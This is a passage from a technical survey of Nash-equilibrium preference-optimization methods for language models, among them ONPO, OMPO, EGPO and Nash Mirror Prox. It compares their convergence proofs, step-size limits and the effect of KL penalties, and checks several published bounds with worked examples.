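1. Sample pairs of responses from π(t) and let a preference model choose the winner of each pair.
2. Fit the next auxiliary policy μ(t+1) to these comparisons, starting from μ(t).
3. Fit the next policy π(t+1) to the same comparisons, starting from μ(t+1).

Both fits minimize the squared loss (Δ − η/2)² over pairs of a winner w and a loser l. Here Δ is log(π(w)/π(l)) under the new policy minus its value under the auxiliary policy that the fit starts from.

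This loss pushes the winner of each comparison up by the same amount, but the same pair can come out either way, so the average push depends on how often each response wins. If people prefer y to y′ with probability P(y ≻ y′), the target for y over y′ is η/2 with that probability and −η/2 otherwise, which averages to η(P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2). In Game 2, where a beats b 60% of the time, the average target is 0.1η, exactly the change in relative logits that mirror descent makes. With more responses, the best fit also averages over the opponents y′ that π(t) produces, so each logit rises by η times the response's margin against π(t), up to a shared constant.

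Minimizing the loss therefore takes a mirror-descent step without estimating each response's win rate. SPPO needs those estimates, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that getting within 0.1 of the true rate requires more than 100 comparisons per response.

In the third step, ONPO reuses the margins that the comparisons measured against π(t) as a prediction of the margins against π(t+1), which doesn't exist yet. Together, the two fits move the logits from μ(t) by 2ηg(t), as the theory requires. Each round of ONPO therefore needs sampling and judging only once, but fitting twice.

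The experiments depart from this scheme in two ways. Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses per prompt and used a tournament to choose one winner and one loser, so the pairs were not independent samples from π(t) and the argument about average targets no longer applies exactly. They also set η to 100, after trying values from 10 to 200, so the target for each fit is an increase of 50 in the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. That is only 0.1 per token for a 500-token response, but with exact fits a step this large would make the method diverge in Game 1. A short training run probably moves the model only part of the way to the loss minimum, which makes the effective step smaller by an unknown amount.

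### Why the average policy's gap falls as 1/T

ONPO's theorem assumes exact updates and concerns π̄, the average of π(1), …, π(T). Its proof starts by summing the margins of a fixed policy u against all T policies. The total is T times the margin of u against π̄, so the duality gap of π̄ is 2/T times the largest total any u can reach. Each policy draws with itself, so the learner's own total is zero and the largest total equals the regret, the amount the learner lost by not playing the best fixed policy throughout.

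For optimistic updates, Syrgkanis and colleagues proved a bound of the form

regret ≤ D/η + η Σ (payoff change)² − (1/(4η)) Σ (policy change)².

Here D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the initial one. The payoff change is the largest change in any response's win rate from one round to the next, and the policy change is the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities.

The first sum measures prediction error. ONPO predicts that win rates will stay the same, so its error is exactly their change. The corresponding bound for plain mirror descent has the squared payoffs instead, which need not shrink as training proceeds. The second sum comes from the KL terms in the update, which penalize changes to the policy.

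In self-play the two sums are closely linked, because the opponent is the learner's own policy. The win rate of y changes between rounds by

Σ P(y ≻ y′)(π(t)(y′) − π(t−1)(y′)),

where the sum runs over all responses y′. This can't exceed the policy change, since no probability P(y ≻ y′) exceeds 1. A round with a bad prediction is therefore a round in which the policy moved a lot. If η is at most 1/2, then η is at most 1/(4η), and each negative term is large enough to cancel the matching positive one. All that remains is D/η and the prediction error of the first round, which contributes at most η. Neither grows with T, so the duality gap of π̄ falls as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain mirror descent.

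Rakhlin and Sridharan had already obtained the 1/T rate for zero-sum games. They also added safeguards for a player whose opponent may not follow the method, such as mixing a little of the uniform policy into each update, but these are unnecessary in self-play.

### The constant in the bound

Zhang and colleagues state the bound as 4√D/T, with η set to the smaller of 1/2 and √D. The proof doesn't support this constant. With η = √D, the remaining terms D/η + η do add up to 2√D, which gives a gap of 4√D/T. But this choice is only available if √D is at most 1/2. D equals the logarithm of one over the initial probability of the rarest response, so with n responses it is at least log n. Even two responses give D ≥ 0.69 and √D ≥ 0.83. The cap of 1/2 therefore applies in every preference game with a real choice, the remaining terms add up to 2D + 1/2, and the bound becomes

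duality gap of π̄ ≤ (4D + 1)/T.

Syrgkanis and colleagues' own corollary for two players at η = 1/2 is also linear in the quantity that corresponds to D.

Game 2 is a counterexample to the version with √D. Suppose the initial policy gives the better response a with probability e^(−16), about one in nine million, so that D = 16. With η = 1/2, each round adds 0.05 to the log-odds of a. After 200 rounds the log-odds have risen from −16 to −6, and the policy still gives a only 0.25% of the time. The average policy has a duality gap of almost 0.2, which is the maximum in this game. This exceeds the stated bound of 4 × 4/200 = 0.08 but is within the corrected bound of 0.325.

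For 500-token responses, as in the extragradient example, D is at least 5,760. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.05 would then take about 6,100 rounds under the stated bound and about 461,000 under the corrected one. ONPO's experiments ran for three or five rounds, so neither bound gives a meaningful guarantee for the trained models. The improvement from 1/√T to 1/T applies only to the exact algorithm over a long run.

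*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) restates the regret bound with the term 1/(8η) for optimistic mirror descent and 1/(4η) for optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader, a related method that adds up all past gradients. ONPO's update has the mirror-descent form, but with the KL divergence both methods produce the same policies, so the 1/(4η) in its proof is justified.

Subtracting 1/2 from every win rate improves the guarantee slightly. It leaves the updates unchanged but halves the bound on how much the payoffs can change. The cancellation then works for η up to 1, and the gap is at most (2D + 1/2)/T. In a game with three responses and a uniform start, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 after 54 gradients. The extragradient bound guarantees the same gap after 44, because it allows η = 2. The optimistic update's twofold saving in Game 1 therefore doesn't appear in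 these guarantees for the average policy.

*A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) extends bounded regret to games beyond this setting. (Hedge is another name for multiplicative weights.) It proves that if every player uses the optimistic update with a small enough constant step size, each player's regret stays bounded however long play continues. Earlier bounds for this method grew with T, most recently as log T. The simple cancellation fails for individual players in games with many players whose interests only partly conflict, because one player's payoffs can change when others move. The theorem does not improve on the result for the symmetric preference game, since the argument above already bounds regret with explicit constants and Ha's proof leaves the constants unspecified.

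### The returned policy and the missing penalty

ONPO's guarantee covers the average policy, but the algorithm returns the last one, π(T), which Zhang and colleagues justify as usual practice in online training. They also acknowledge that the last policy of plain mirror descent may not converge in their game, because the game has no penalty. The last policy of the optimistic update does converge in Game 1 and, as Orabona proved, in general for a small enough step size. Still, ONPO's theorem does not bound the gap of the last policy, which is the one a developer would deploy.

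The penalty is deliberately left out because the proof fails with it. In the regularized game, a response's payoff includes a term in the logarithm of its own probability. The change in payoff then contains log(π(t)(y)/π(t−1)(y)), which can be large even when the policy barely changes. If a response's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, it changes by less than one in a million, but its logarithm changes by 6.9. The negative terms can't cancel a payoff change that is so large relative to the policy change.

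Zhang and colleagues add that the game doesn't need the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference, because the update already keeps each policy near the previous one. This is only partly convincing, because small updates can add up to a large change. In Game 2 the log-odds of *a* increase without limit, so the policy eventually moves away from any reference. That suits a developer who wants the original equilibrium, but not one who has a reason to stay near the reference. In a run of a few rounds, the number of rounds and the step size, rather than the game itself, control the distance from the reference.

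### Conversations with several turns

ONPO compares single responses. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, extended the optimistic update to conversations of H turns with Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO). Two players receive the same opening prompt and hold separate conversations. At every turn, a preference model compares the two conversations so far, and a player's payoff is the sum of its win probabilities over all turns. The framework also covers mathematical reasoning, with each step of a solution as a turn.

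In a multi-turn conversation, an early response changes which situations arise later, so the payoff is no longer linear in each player's policy. Wu and colleagues restore linearity by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, the probability that the conversation reaches a given state at a given turn and the model then gives a particular response. In these variables the game again has a payoff matrix, and OMPO applies the one-line update with 2g(t) − g(t−1). For a single turn, OMPO reduces to the optimistic update described above. Because the game is symmetric, OMPO needs only one policy, which plays against itself.

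The guarantee again concerns an average, this time of occupancy measures. If the initial policy gives every combination of state and response an occupancy of at least d_min, OMPO finds a policy that no opponent beats by more than ε after

10H log(1/d_min) / (ηε)

updates. (Wu and colleagues write β for η.) For their non-optimistic method, MPO, which makes a mirror-descent step at every turn, they prove a bound of 16H⁴ log(1/π_min)/ε², where π_min is the smallest probability that the initial policy gives any response.

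The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε is the same as for single responses. The improvement in H is smaller than it looks, because d_min shrinks as conversations get longer. If each turn has n possible responses, the initial policy is uniform and user messages are predictable, then log(1/d_min) is H log n, so OMPO's bound grows with H² and MPO's with H⁴.

The practical version generates five responses at each turn and keeps those from the previous round. It estimates win rates against both sets, combines them as twice the current rate minus the previous one, and trains the model to change its log-probabilities in proportion. A tunable constant replaces the normalizing term. The prediction requires extra comparisons, but no second model or additional responses. To save computation, the main experiments scored each response only by the preference at its own turn.

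Wu and colleagues first tested both methods on ten random gridworlds, small artificial environments where they could compute every payoff exactly. OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO needed about 2,000.

The difference was much smaller for language models. On MT-Bench-101, a test of multi-turn conversation, GPT-4o mini rated responses from versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model scored 6.22. After three rounds, MPO reached 6.73 and OMPO 6.78, ahead of SPPO at 6.58. Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved 87.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training with OMPO, and 87.3% after training with MPO. With either method, it solved 57.9% of the harder problems in MATH, up from 55.4% for the original model.

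MPO and OMPO differ mainly in the prediction term, so comparing them isolates the effect of optimism better than comparing OMPO with other methods. On MT-Bench-101, MPO achieves more than 90% of OMPO's gain. However, three rounds are a weak test of a faster long-run rate, especially since OMPO's first round uses the MPO update, without the prediction term.

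## Linear convergence in the regularized game

The KL penalty breaks ONPO's regret proof but makes a stronger kind of guarantee possible. In the regularized game, extragradient and optimistic updates bring the final policy to the equilibrium at a linear rate, without averaging. Two methods for language models, Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) and Nash Mirror Prox, have proofs of such convergence. Both make the same update when a policy is a table of logits, but only EGPO's published rate gets worse as the number of responses n grows.

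### What the penalty adds

The penalty adds β log(π/π_ref) to the operator F, which raises ⟨F(π) − F(π′), π − π′⟩ from zero to β(KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π)). By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least β‖π − π′‖₁², so the regularized operator is strongly monotone.

A strongly monotone game can have only one equilibrium. If π and π′ were both equilibria, then ⟨F(π), π′ − π⟩ and ⟨F(π′), π − π′⟩ would both be at least zero. Adding them gives ⟨F(π) − F(π′), π − π′⟩ ≤ 0, which strong monotonicity allows only if π = π′. The original game is not strongly monotone and can have many equilibria. For example, if two responses tie with each other and beat all the rest, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. The regularized game's equilibrium, π_β, has logits θ_β = θ_ref + Aπ_β/β. When the reference is uniform, economists call it the quantal response equilibrium and use it to model players who see their payoffs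 with random noise.

The linear rate is easiest to see in the proximal point method, which with the penalty becomes

θ⁺ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηAπ⁺.

The step moves the logits a fraction ηβ of the way to the reference and then adds the margins. Using the equilibrium condition to replace θ_ref gives

θ⁺ − (1 − ηβ)θ − ηβθ_β = ηA(π⁺ − π_β).

Now take the product of both sides with π⁺ − π_β. The right-hand side vanishes because A is skew-symmetric, and the left-hand side rearranges to

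KL(π_β‖π⁺) = (1 − ηβ)KL(π_β‖π) − (1 − ηβ)KL(π⁺‖π) − ηβKL(π⁺‖π_β).

When ηβ ≤ 1, the last two terms can only reduce the divergence, so each step multiplies it by at most 1 − ηβ. Without the penalty, the divergence falls by KL(π⁺‖π), which can be tiny when the policy moves slowly. The penalty guarantees that the divergence shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at every step.

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, prove this result and use it as a benchmark. They point out that with η = 1/β, a single step reaches the exact equilibrium. Computing that step is as hard as finding the equilibrium, because its equation is then the equilibrium condition.

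### The predictive update

Cen and colleagues' practical method replaces the unknown π⁺ with a trial policy:

θ½ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηAπ

θ⁺ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηAπ½

They call this the predictive update. Their version has two players with separate policies and rewards each player for the entropy of its policy, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. (They write τ for β.)

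Standard Mirror Prox would evaluate the whole gradient at the trial policy, including the penalty. The predictive update looks ahead only for the margins, and both lines evaluate the penalty at the starting point. This avoids the problem that stopped ONPO's proof, because the logarithms never enter the prediction error. As in the game without a penalty, that error is η(π⁺ − π½)ᵀA(π½ − π), which is at most η/2 times KL(π⁺‖π½) + KL(π½‖π). The update supplies the negative terms −KL(π⁺‖π½) and −(1 − ηβ)KL(π½‖π), and these are large enough to cancel the error whenever

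η ≤ 1/(β + 1/2).

For such step sizes, each iteration multiplies the divergence from π_β by at most 1 − ηβ, as in the proximal method. The argument works for any reference policy that gives every response positive probability.

The theorem of Cen and colleagues assumes exact margins and a constant step size of at most 1/(β + 2‖A‖∞), where ‖A‖∞ is the size of the largest entry of A. It then guarantees that

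KL(π_β‖π(t)) ≤ (1 − ηβ)ᵗ KL(π_β‖π(0)).

With centred payoffs, the limit on η is 1/(β + 1), which is stricter than the limit above because the theorem also covers the trial policies and the duality gap of the regularized game. At β = 0.1, the bound shrinks by about 9% per step, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 48 steps. The number of responses, n, affects only the starting divergence, which is at most log n from a uniform start. The theorem also bounds the largest error in any response's log-probability. This matters for rare responses because a policy can make one a thousand times too likely with little effect on the KL divergence.

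The same theorem covers an optimistic version, whose step size can be at most 1/2 for β up to 1/2. At β = 0.1, a hundredfold reduction then takes about 90 steps with one gradient each, while the predictive update takes 48 steps and about 97 gradients. In Game 1 the optimistic update needed about half as many gradients as the predictive update, but these bounds, like the guarantees for average policies, reflect almost none of that difference.

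### What the second gradient contributes

Mirror descent also converges linearly in the regularized game if its steps are small enough, so the penalty alone already stops the spiral. The second gradient matters when the penalty is weak. Near the equilibrium of Game 1 with a uniform reference, one mirror-descent step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − ηβ)² + η²/12.

The η²/12 term is the outward drift along the tangent. The penalty's inward pull outweighs this drift only if η shrinks roughly in proportion to β, and the best possible factor is 1/(1 + 12β²). The predictive update has no outward drift, so it can keep η near 2 however small β is. The table gives the approximate number of steps each method needs to reduce the KL divergence a hundredfold near the equilibrium.

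| β | Mirror descent, best step size | Predictive update, η = 1/(β + 1/2) | General bound for the predictive update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41 | 7 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 3,840 | 16 | 233 |
| 0.001 | 384,000 | 18 | 2,305 |

Even though it computes two gradients per step, the predictive update reduces the total number of gradient evaluations by a factor of about three at β = 0.1 and more than a hundred at β = 0.01. It therefore helps most when a developer wants only a light penalty.

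The general bound is pessimistic for Game 1, where the rotation helps the predictive update converge. It is closer to the actual rate in Game 2, where the margins don't depend on the opponent and the error in the log-odds is multiplied by exactly 1 − ηβ at each step. At β = 0.01 and the same step size, reducing the KL a hundredfold takes about 116 steps.

### EGPO and the number of responses

EGPO is the predictive update with a single policy for both players. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues assumes one logit per response and allows any starting policy. With exact margins and a step size of

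η ≤ 1/(β + 2n + 1),

it guarantees the same contraction by 1 − ηβ per step. (They write |𝒴| for n.) It also bounds the divergence in the other direction, KL(π(T)‖π_β), and the duality gap of the regularized game, with larger constants but the same rate. When the margins are noisy estimates, the policy converges at this rate to within a distance that depends on the noise.

The 2n in the step-size limit makes the guarantee very weak for large response sets. With β = 0.1 and ten responses, η can be at most 0.047, and a hundredfold reduction in KL takes about 970 steps. With a million responses, the same reduction takes about 92 million steps, and there are far more than a million possible ten-word sentences.

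However, the factor of n comes from the proof, not the algorithm. Zhou and colleagues bound the prediction error by a norm of the preference matrix P times the ℓ1 norms of the two policy differences. For the matrix norm they use the largest absolute row sum, ‖P‖∞, which is at most n. The largest absolute entry, which is at most 1 (or 1/2 after centring), would be enough, because each term in the error is one entry of P times one entry from each policy difference. Cen and colleagues bound the error this way, which is why their theorem for essentially the same update has no factor of n.

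Following the stricter limit would slow training unnecessarily. In Game 1 with β = 0.1, EGPO's limit is η = 0.14, and reducing the error a hundredfold near the equilibrium takes about 153 steps. With η = 1.67, which the argument above allows, it takes about seven steps.

### Nash Mirror Prox

Tiapkin and colleagues define each half of their update as a minimization. Starting from π(k), Nash Mirror Prox computes

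π½ = the policy π that minimizes π(k)ᵀAπ + β KL(π‖π_ref) + (β/λ) KL(π‖π(k)),

π(k+1) = the policy π that minimizes π½ᵀAπ + β KL(π‖π_ref) + (β/λ) KL(π‖π(k)).

The first term is the opponent's margin, the second is the penalty, and the third keeps the new policy near π(k). The number λ controls how far each step may go. (The paper calls it η, but it is not the weight on the payoff gradient.)

The theorem requires β ≤ 1/2, λ ≤ 2β, a start at the reference policy and an exact solution of both minimizations. After K steps,

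KL(π_β‖π(K)) ≤ (1 + λ)⁻ᴷ / (2β).

Neither the rate nor the constant depends on n. The constant 1/(2β) bounds the initial divergence because π_β, as the equilibrium of the regularized game, cannot lose to the reference. Its penalty β KL(π_β‖π_ref) is therefore at most its margin over the reference, which is at most 1/2. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, a hundredfold reduction takes about 25 steps. The theorem also gives linear rates for the duality gap of the regularized game and for the largest error in the log-probabilities.

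Tiapkin and colleagues present the absence of n as an advantage over EGPO. But for a table of logits, both minimizations have closed-form solutions. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives

θ½ = θ/(1 + λ) + λθ_ref/(1 + λ) + λAπ/(β(1 + λ)).

This is the first line of EGPO with η = λ/(β(1 + λ)), since ηβ is then λ/(1 + λ). The second minimization likewise matches the second line. The conditions also agree, because λ = 2β corresponds to η = 1/(β + 1/2), the limit derived above. For tabular policies, Nash Mirror Prox is therefore EGPO with a better proof and a larger permitted step. The algorithms differ only when a neural network represents the policy. Nash Mirror Prox's minimizations then have no closed form, so it has to approximate them with many gradient steps, whereas EGPO takes a single gradient step for each half of its update.

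### Comparing the rates

Zhou and colleagues and Tiapkin and colleagues both compare their rates with those of three other methods for the regularized game:

- Nash-MD is the mirror-descent method from the paper that introduced Nash learning from human feedback. It mixes the current policy with the reference, then takes a mirror-descent step from that mixture and against it. With a constant step size, it converges linearly to within an error of order η/β and then stops improving. Reducing η as training gets longer removes this floor but leaves a rate of only 1/T.
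- Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) is a small modification of mirror descent. Its theorem assumes that the policy's log-probabilities stay within a fixed distance of the reference's throughout training. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption.
- Magnetic Preference Optimization is unrelated to the multi-turn method MPO, although it has the same abbreviation. It uses only the first half of the Nash Mirror Prox step. Its rate of (1 + β²)⁻ᵀ has the same quadratic dependence on β as mirror descent in Game 1.

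The table shows the published bounds on KL(π_β‖π) for exact gradients, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Bound after T steps | Gradients per step | Steps for a hundredfold reduction at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 1/(β²T) | 1 | 100 times as many as before |
| INPO | 1/(β²T) | 1 | 100 times as many as before |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | (1 + β²)⁻ᵀ | 1 | 463 |
| EGPO | (1 − β/(β + 2n + 1))ᵀ | 2 | 970 for n = 10, 92 million for n = 1,000,000 |
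| Predictive update | (1 − β/(β + 1))ᵀ | 2 | 48 |
| Optimistic version | (1 − β/2)ᵀ | 1 | 90 |
| Nash Mirror Prox | (1 + 2β)⁻ᵀ | 2 | 25 |

Zhou and colleagues measure convergence by the number of updates, while Tiapkin and colleagues measure it by the number of preference queries. Each update takes two queries, so Tiapkin and colleagues give the rate for Nash Mirror Prox as (1 + 2β) to the power −N/2 after N queries. Their entry for EGPO seems to use the rate per update without this conversion, which makes EGPO look twice as fast as it should on their scale. In the exact theorems, one query returns the full list of margins against a policy, which no finite number of human comparisons can provide exactly.

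### Faster rates when preferences are nearly transitive

All these bounds allow for the worst possible cycle, but real preferences may be mostly transitive. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure how far a game is from having no cycles. In the present notation, they give each response y a score f(y) and approximate its margin over y′ by f(y) − f(y′). Their measure, c, is the largest error that remains under the best choice of scores. It is zero in Game 2 and 1/2, the largest possible value, in Game 1, where no choice of scores helps.

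In each round of their algorithm, the opponent plays its exact best response to the current policy in the regularized game, and the policy then takes a step against that opponent. Each round multiplies the KL divergence by at most 1/(1 + β²/c²). In Game 1 at β = 0.1, a hundredfold reduction takes about 117 rounds, which is much slower than Nash Mirror Prox, while in Game 2 one round is enough.

The same measure improves the extragradient bound. The prediction error multiplies A on both sides by a difference between two policies, and the entries of each difference sum to zero. Any part of A that comes from scores therefore cancels, so c can replace the 1/2 in the step-size limit. The step size can then be as large as 1/(β + c), and the divergence shrinks by at least the factor 1/(1 + β/c) per step. This bound is better than the alternating algorithm's when c is above β and worse when c is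 below β.

Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses. The largest margin is 0.38, but c is only 0.027 because differences in scores fit the margins well. At β = 0.1, a hundredfold reduction takes about three steps under the extragradient bound, two under the alternating bound and 25 under the general bound.

Using these larger steps requires an estimate of c. Koriyama and Liang show that scoring each response by its average margin against the reference gives a largest error of at most 3c. Computing that error still requires checking every pair of responses, so for a language model c would have to be guessed, and a guess that is too low could make the step too large for the algorithm to converge.

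### Making the penalty small enough

So far the target has been π_β, which generally isn't an equilibrium of the original game. Cen and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and Tiapkin and colleagues all use the same argument to get close to an original equilibrium. With a uniform reference, the earlier bound of 2β log n on the penalties' effect gives, for any policy π,

original gap of π ≤ regularized gap of π + 2β log n.

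Setting β = ε/(4 log n) makes the second term ε/2, so the original gap falls below a tolerance ε once training brings the first term down to at most ε/2 as well. At a linear rate with constant η, each constant-factor reduction takes about 1/(ηβ) steps, so the total is proportional to (log n)/ε, times a further logarithmic factor. The 1/ε rate reported in all three papers comes from this calculation. For EGPO, it holds only if η stays fixed. Under the EGPO paper's step-size limit, η shrinks as 1/n and the total grows to about n/ε.

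For a tolerance of 0.05, the theorems give these numbers of steps:

| Responses | β | Nash Mirror Prox | EGPO with its published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.011 | 850 | 6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 13,400 | 92 billion |

For 500-token responses, with log n at about 5,760, β would have to be about two millionths, and Nash Mirror Prox would need about 8.3 million steps. Extragradient without a penalty guarantees the same gap for the average of its trial policies after 22 steps with three responses and about 115,000 with 500-token responses. At least according to these bounds, guaranteeing the gap for a single final policy takes far more steps. Unlike some earlier last-iterate theorems for optimistic updates, the argument works even if the original game has several equilibria.

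Shrinking β can bring the bias below a given tolerance but never removes it. A developer who later wants to halve the gap has to halve β and continue training, which then converges about half as fast. Cen and colleagues suggest lowering β gradually during training, but their theorem covers only a fixed β.

The argument also depends on the uniform reference, but developers normally use a fine-tuned model. In Game 2 with ε = 0.05, the rule gives β = 0.018. With a uniform reference, the regularized equilibrium plays the better response 99.6% of the time, and its gap is below 0.001. If the reference instead gives that response a probability of e^(−16), about 1 in 9 million, the equilibrium for the same β plays it only about 1 time in 35,000. The gap stays at almost 0.2, the maximum in this game, even though training has converged perfectly.

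For a general reference, log n becomes the logarithm of one over the reference's smallest probability. In this example that is 16 instead of 0.69, so β must be 23 times smaller. A fine-tuned language model gives most strings of tokens far less probability than a uniform policy does, which makes the required β even smaller. If the reference gives a response zero probability, the regularized equilibrium never produces it, regardless of β.

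Staying close to a uniform reference serves none of the purposes for which developers want a penalty, because almost all strings of tokens are gibberish. Tiapkin and colleagues recommend a reference that is uniform over only the responses that some equilibrium of the original game uses. Their guarantee still holds, but choosing this reference requires knowing in advance which responses those are.

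## Reaching the original equilibrium without a penalty

A fixed-weight penalty keeps the final policy from reaching the original equilibrium. Without a penalty, the final policy of the optimistic update converges to an original equilibrium in every preference game if the step size is small enough. The convergence rate depends on where the equilibrium lies, and in some games no useful rate exists.

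### Convergence with and without a unique equilibrium

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, first proved that the final policy of the optimistic update converges in zero-sum games. They assumed the game has only one equilibrium and gave no convergence rate. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization*, proved a linear rate under the same assumption.

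The assumption of a unique equilibrium fits language poorly. Suppose we add a fourth response to Game 1, a paraphrase of rock that people treat as the same answer. Any policy is then an equilibrium if it gives paper and scissors a third each and splits the remaining third between rock and its paraphrase in any way. Non-uniqueness is harmless here because the two versions of rock always have the same margin, so their ratio never changes and their total probability behaves exactly as rock's does in Game 1.

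Other ties are harder to remove. Suppose people are indifferent between a and b, but prefer a to c 60% of the time and b to c 70% of the time. Every mixture of a and b is an equilibrium, but we cannot treat a and b as a single response because their win rates against c differ.

Orabona's theorem covers such games. In a preference game, the policy converges to some equilibrium for any step size below 2/3 and any start that gives every response positive probability. The proof follows Popov's argument for ordinary distance to show that the steps shrink to zero. This doesn't establish convergence to an equilibrium, because a multiplicative update can also stall near a policy that leaves out a winning response. Orabona's key lemma shows that no policy the iterates approach again and again leaves out a winning response. Roughly, the missing response's logit would rise at every step near such a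 policy, so its probability would grow exponentially and couldn't stay negligible. Orabona proved the lemma with the help of ChatGPT 5.5.

The theorem gives no rate, but one can be calculated directly for some games. In the game with a, b and c, the log-odds of c against either other response fall by at least 0.1η at every step, whatever the policy. The duality gap is 0.4 times the probability of c, so it converges to zero linearly.

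### A linear rate for preference games

Chen and colleagues prove a linear rate for preference games that may have many equilibria. The version of the update in their experiments is the two-line form introduced earlier. (Another display in their paper reverses the sign of the payoff, which would make the policy seek losing responses.) The theorem has three premises:

- At least one equilibrium gives every response positive probability.
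- Every step uses the exact margins of all responses, not estimates from a sample.
- The step size satisfies ηL < 1/2, where L is the size of the largest entry of A. Since L is at most 1/2, any η below 1 is allowed.

Training can start from any policy that gives every response positive probability. After a burn-in period of bounded length, the KL divergence from an equilibrium π\* shrinks at a linear rate. This also bounds the duality gap, whose square is at most twice the KL divergence.

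When an equilibrium has full support, the policy converges to the equilibrium π\* closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. Every response ties with every equilibrium, so each step changes the KL divergence from all equilibria by the same amount, and the closest one stays the closest. From a uniform start, π\* is the equilibrium with the highest entropy. In Game 1 with the paraphrase, it gives each version of rock probability one sixth.

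Two properties of the game determine the rate. The first is ε, the smallest probability in π\*. The second, C, measures how clearly the margins reveal that a policy is not an equilibrium. For each policy, one divides the largest margin against it, ignoring signs, by the total absolute difference between its probabilities and those of the nearest equilibrium. C is the smallest value of this ratio. After the burn-in, the KL divergence falls at a rate of order

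η²ε³C² per step.

(The formal theorem also divides this rate by 1 − 4η²L², but the proof sketch does not. Dividing would make the guarantee improve without limit as η approached its cap, so the factor is probably a misprint.)

In Game 1, ε is 1/3 and C is 3/8, so the formula gives η²/192. The true rate near the equilibrium is about η²/12, so the formula is only 16 times too small, ignoring a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The rate of Wei and colleagues replaces ε³ with exp(−3 log n/ε). For ten responses and a uniform equilibrium, this changes the factor from 10⁻³ to 10⁻³⁰.

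*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a class of games that includes every zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium. Its theorem covers both the extragradient and optimistic updates, so it provides the rate missing from the earlier argument for extragradient in logits. The theorem needs no burn-in, but its rate depends on a constant that varies with the game and the starting policy and has no explicit formula. It also requires η to be at most 1/880. At that step size, the optimistic update would need about 86 million steps to reduce the distance a hundredfold in Game 1, compared with 32 at η = 1.5. The paper also shows that plain mirror descent moves away from a full-support equilibrium at a geometric rate while it stays within a fixed KL divergence of that equilibrium.

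| Theorem | Requirement on the equilibrium | Rate for the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and Panageas | Unique | None given |
| Wei and colleagues | Unique | Linear, exponentially slow in 1/ε |
| Orabona | None | None given |
| Chen and colleagues | Full support | Linear after a burn-in, polynomial in 1/ε |
| Lazarsfeld and colleagues | Full support | Linear, constant not explicit |

### What happens during the burn-in

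The burn-in matters when training starts near the edge of the simplex, where some responses are very rare. Suppose that in Game 1 the starting policy gives paper and scissors a probability of one in a million each, and rock the rest. Paper beats rock, so at η = 0.5 its log-odds against rock rise by 0.25 per step, and the two become equally likely after about 55 steps. By then the probability of scissors, which loses to rock, has dropped to about one in a trillion. Scissors needs about 110 more steps to overtake paper as the most likely response.

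Chen and colleagues divide the burn-in into two cases, which alternate in this example. In the subgame case, a response has both substantial probability and a substantial margin. The policy then moves far in one step, and the proof can bound how much the KL divergence falls. This happens in Game 1 while the lead changes from one response to the next.

In the marginal case, the common responses are nearly in equilibrium among themselves, but a rare response beats them. For example, if a policy almost always plays rock, rock ties with itself but loses to paper. The KL divergence hardly changes for many steps because the winning response is still too rare to matter. A response with probability p and margin m needs roughly log(1/p)/(ηm) steps to become common.

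To show progress during these stretches, the proof adds a second quantity to the KL divergence, built from the margins and the log-ratios between the policy's probabilities and those of π\*. This quantity falls as the rare response's logit grows, even when the probabilities barely change. A weighted sum of the two falls throughout the burn-in, which limits how long the burn-in can last.

In Game 1, one can estimate directly how long the policy takes to get near the equilibrium. While the lead passes from one response to another and the third has negligible probability, the log-odds between the two leaders change by the same amount at every step, so the optimistic forecast is exact and each step is a proximal point step. Over each change of lead, the KL divergence falls by about η/4, or 0.125 at η = 0.5. The divergence starts at 8.1, so the policy goes through about 65 changes of lead, which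 take roughly 4,000 steps. Near the equilibrium, reducing the distance a hundredfold takes only 428 steps.

The bound in the theorem is much larger. Unless η is very small, it is of order

D³(ηL)²n² / ((1 − 4η²L²)C⁴ε⁶),

where D is the initial KL divergence from π\*. For this example the expression comes to about 15 million steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse either stage tightly.

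### Does a full-support equilibrium exist?

The set of possible responses to a prompt includes off-topic answers and random strings of tokens. A full-support equilibrium would produce each of these with positive probability, and each would win exactly half the time against it. People almost always prefer a sensible answer to gibberish, so a real preference game over all possible responses is very unlikely to have such an equilibrium. Game 2 does not have one, because response b wins only 40% of the time against its equilibrium.

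The premise also fails for a reason that has nothing to do with quality. A full-support equilibrium satisfies Aπ\* = 0, which requires the determinant of A to be zero. For an even number of responses, this happens only if the preferences satisfy an exact equation. With four responses, the equation is

A₁₂A₃₄ − A₁₃A₂₄ + A₁₄A₂₃ = 0,

and almost any small change in the preferences breaks it. A typical preference game with an even number of responses therefore has no full-support equilibrium.

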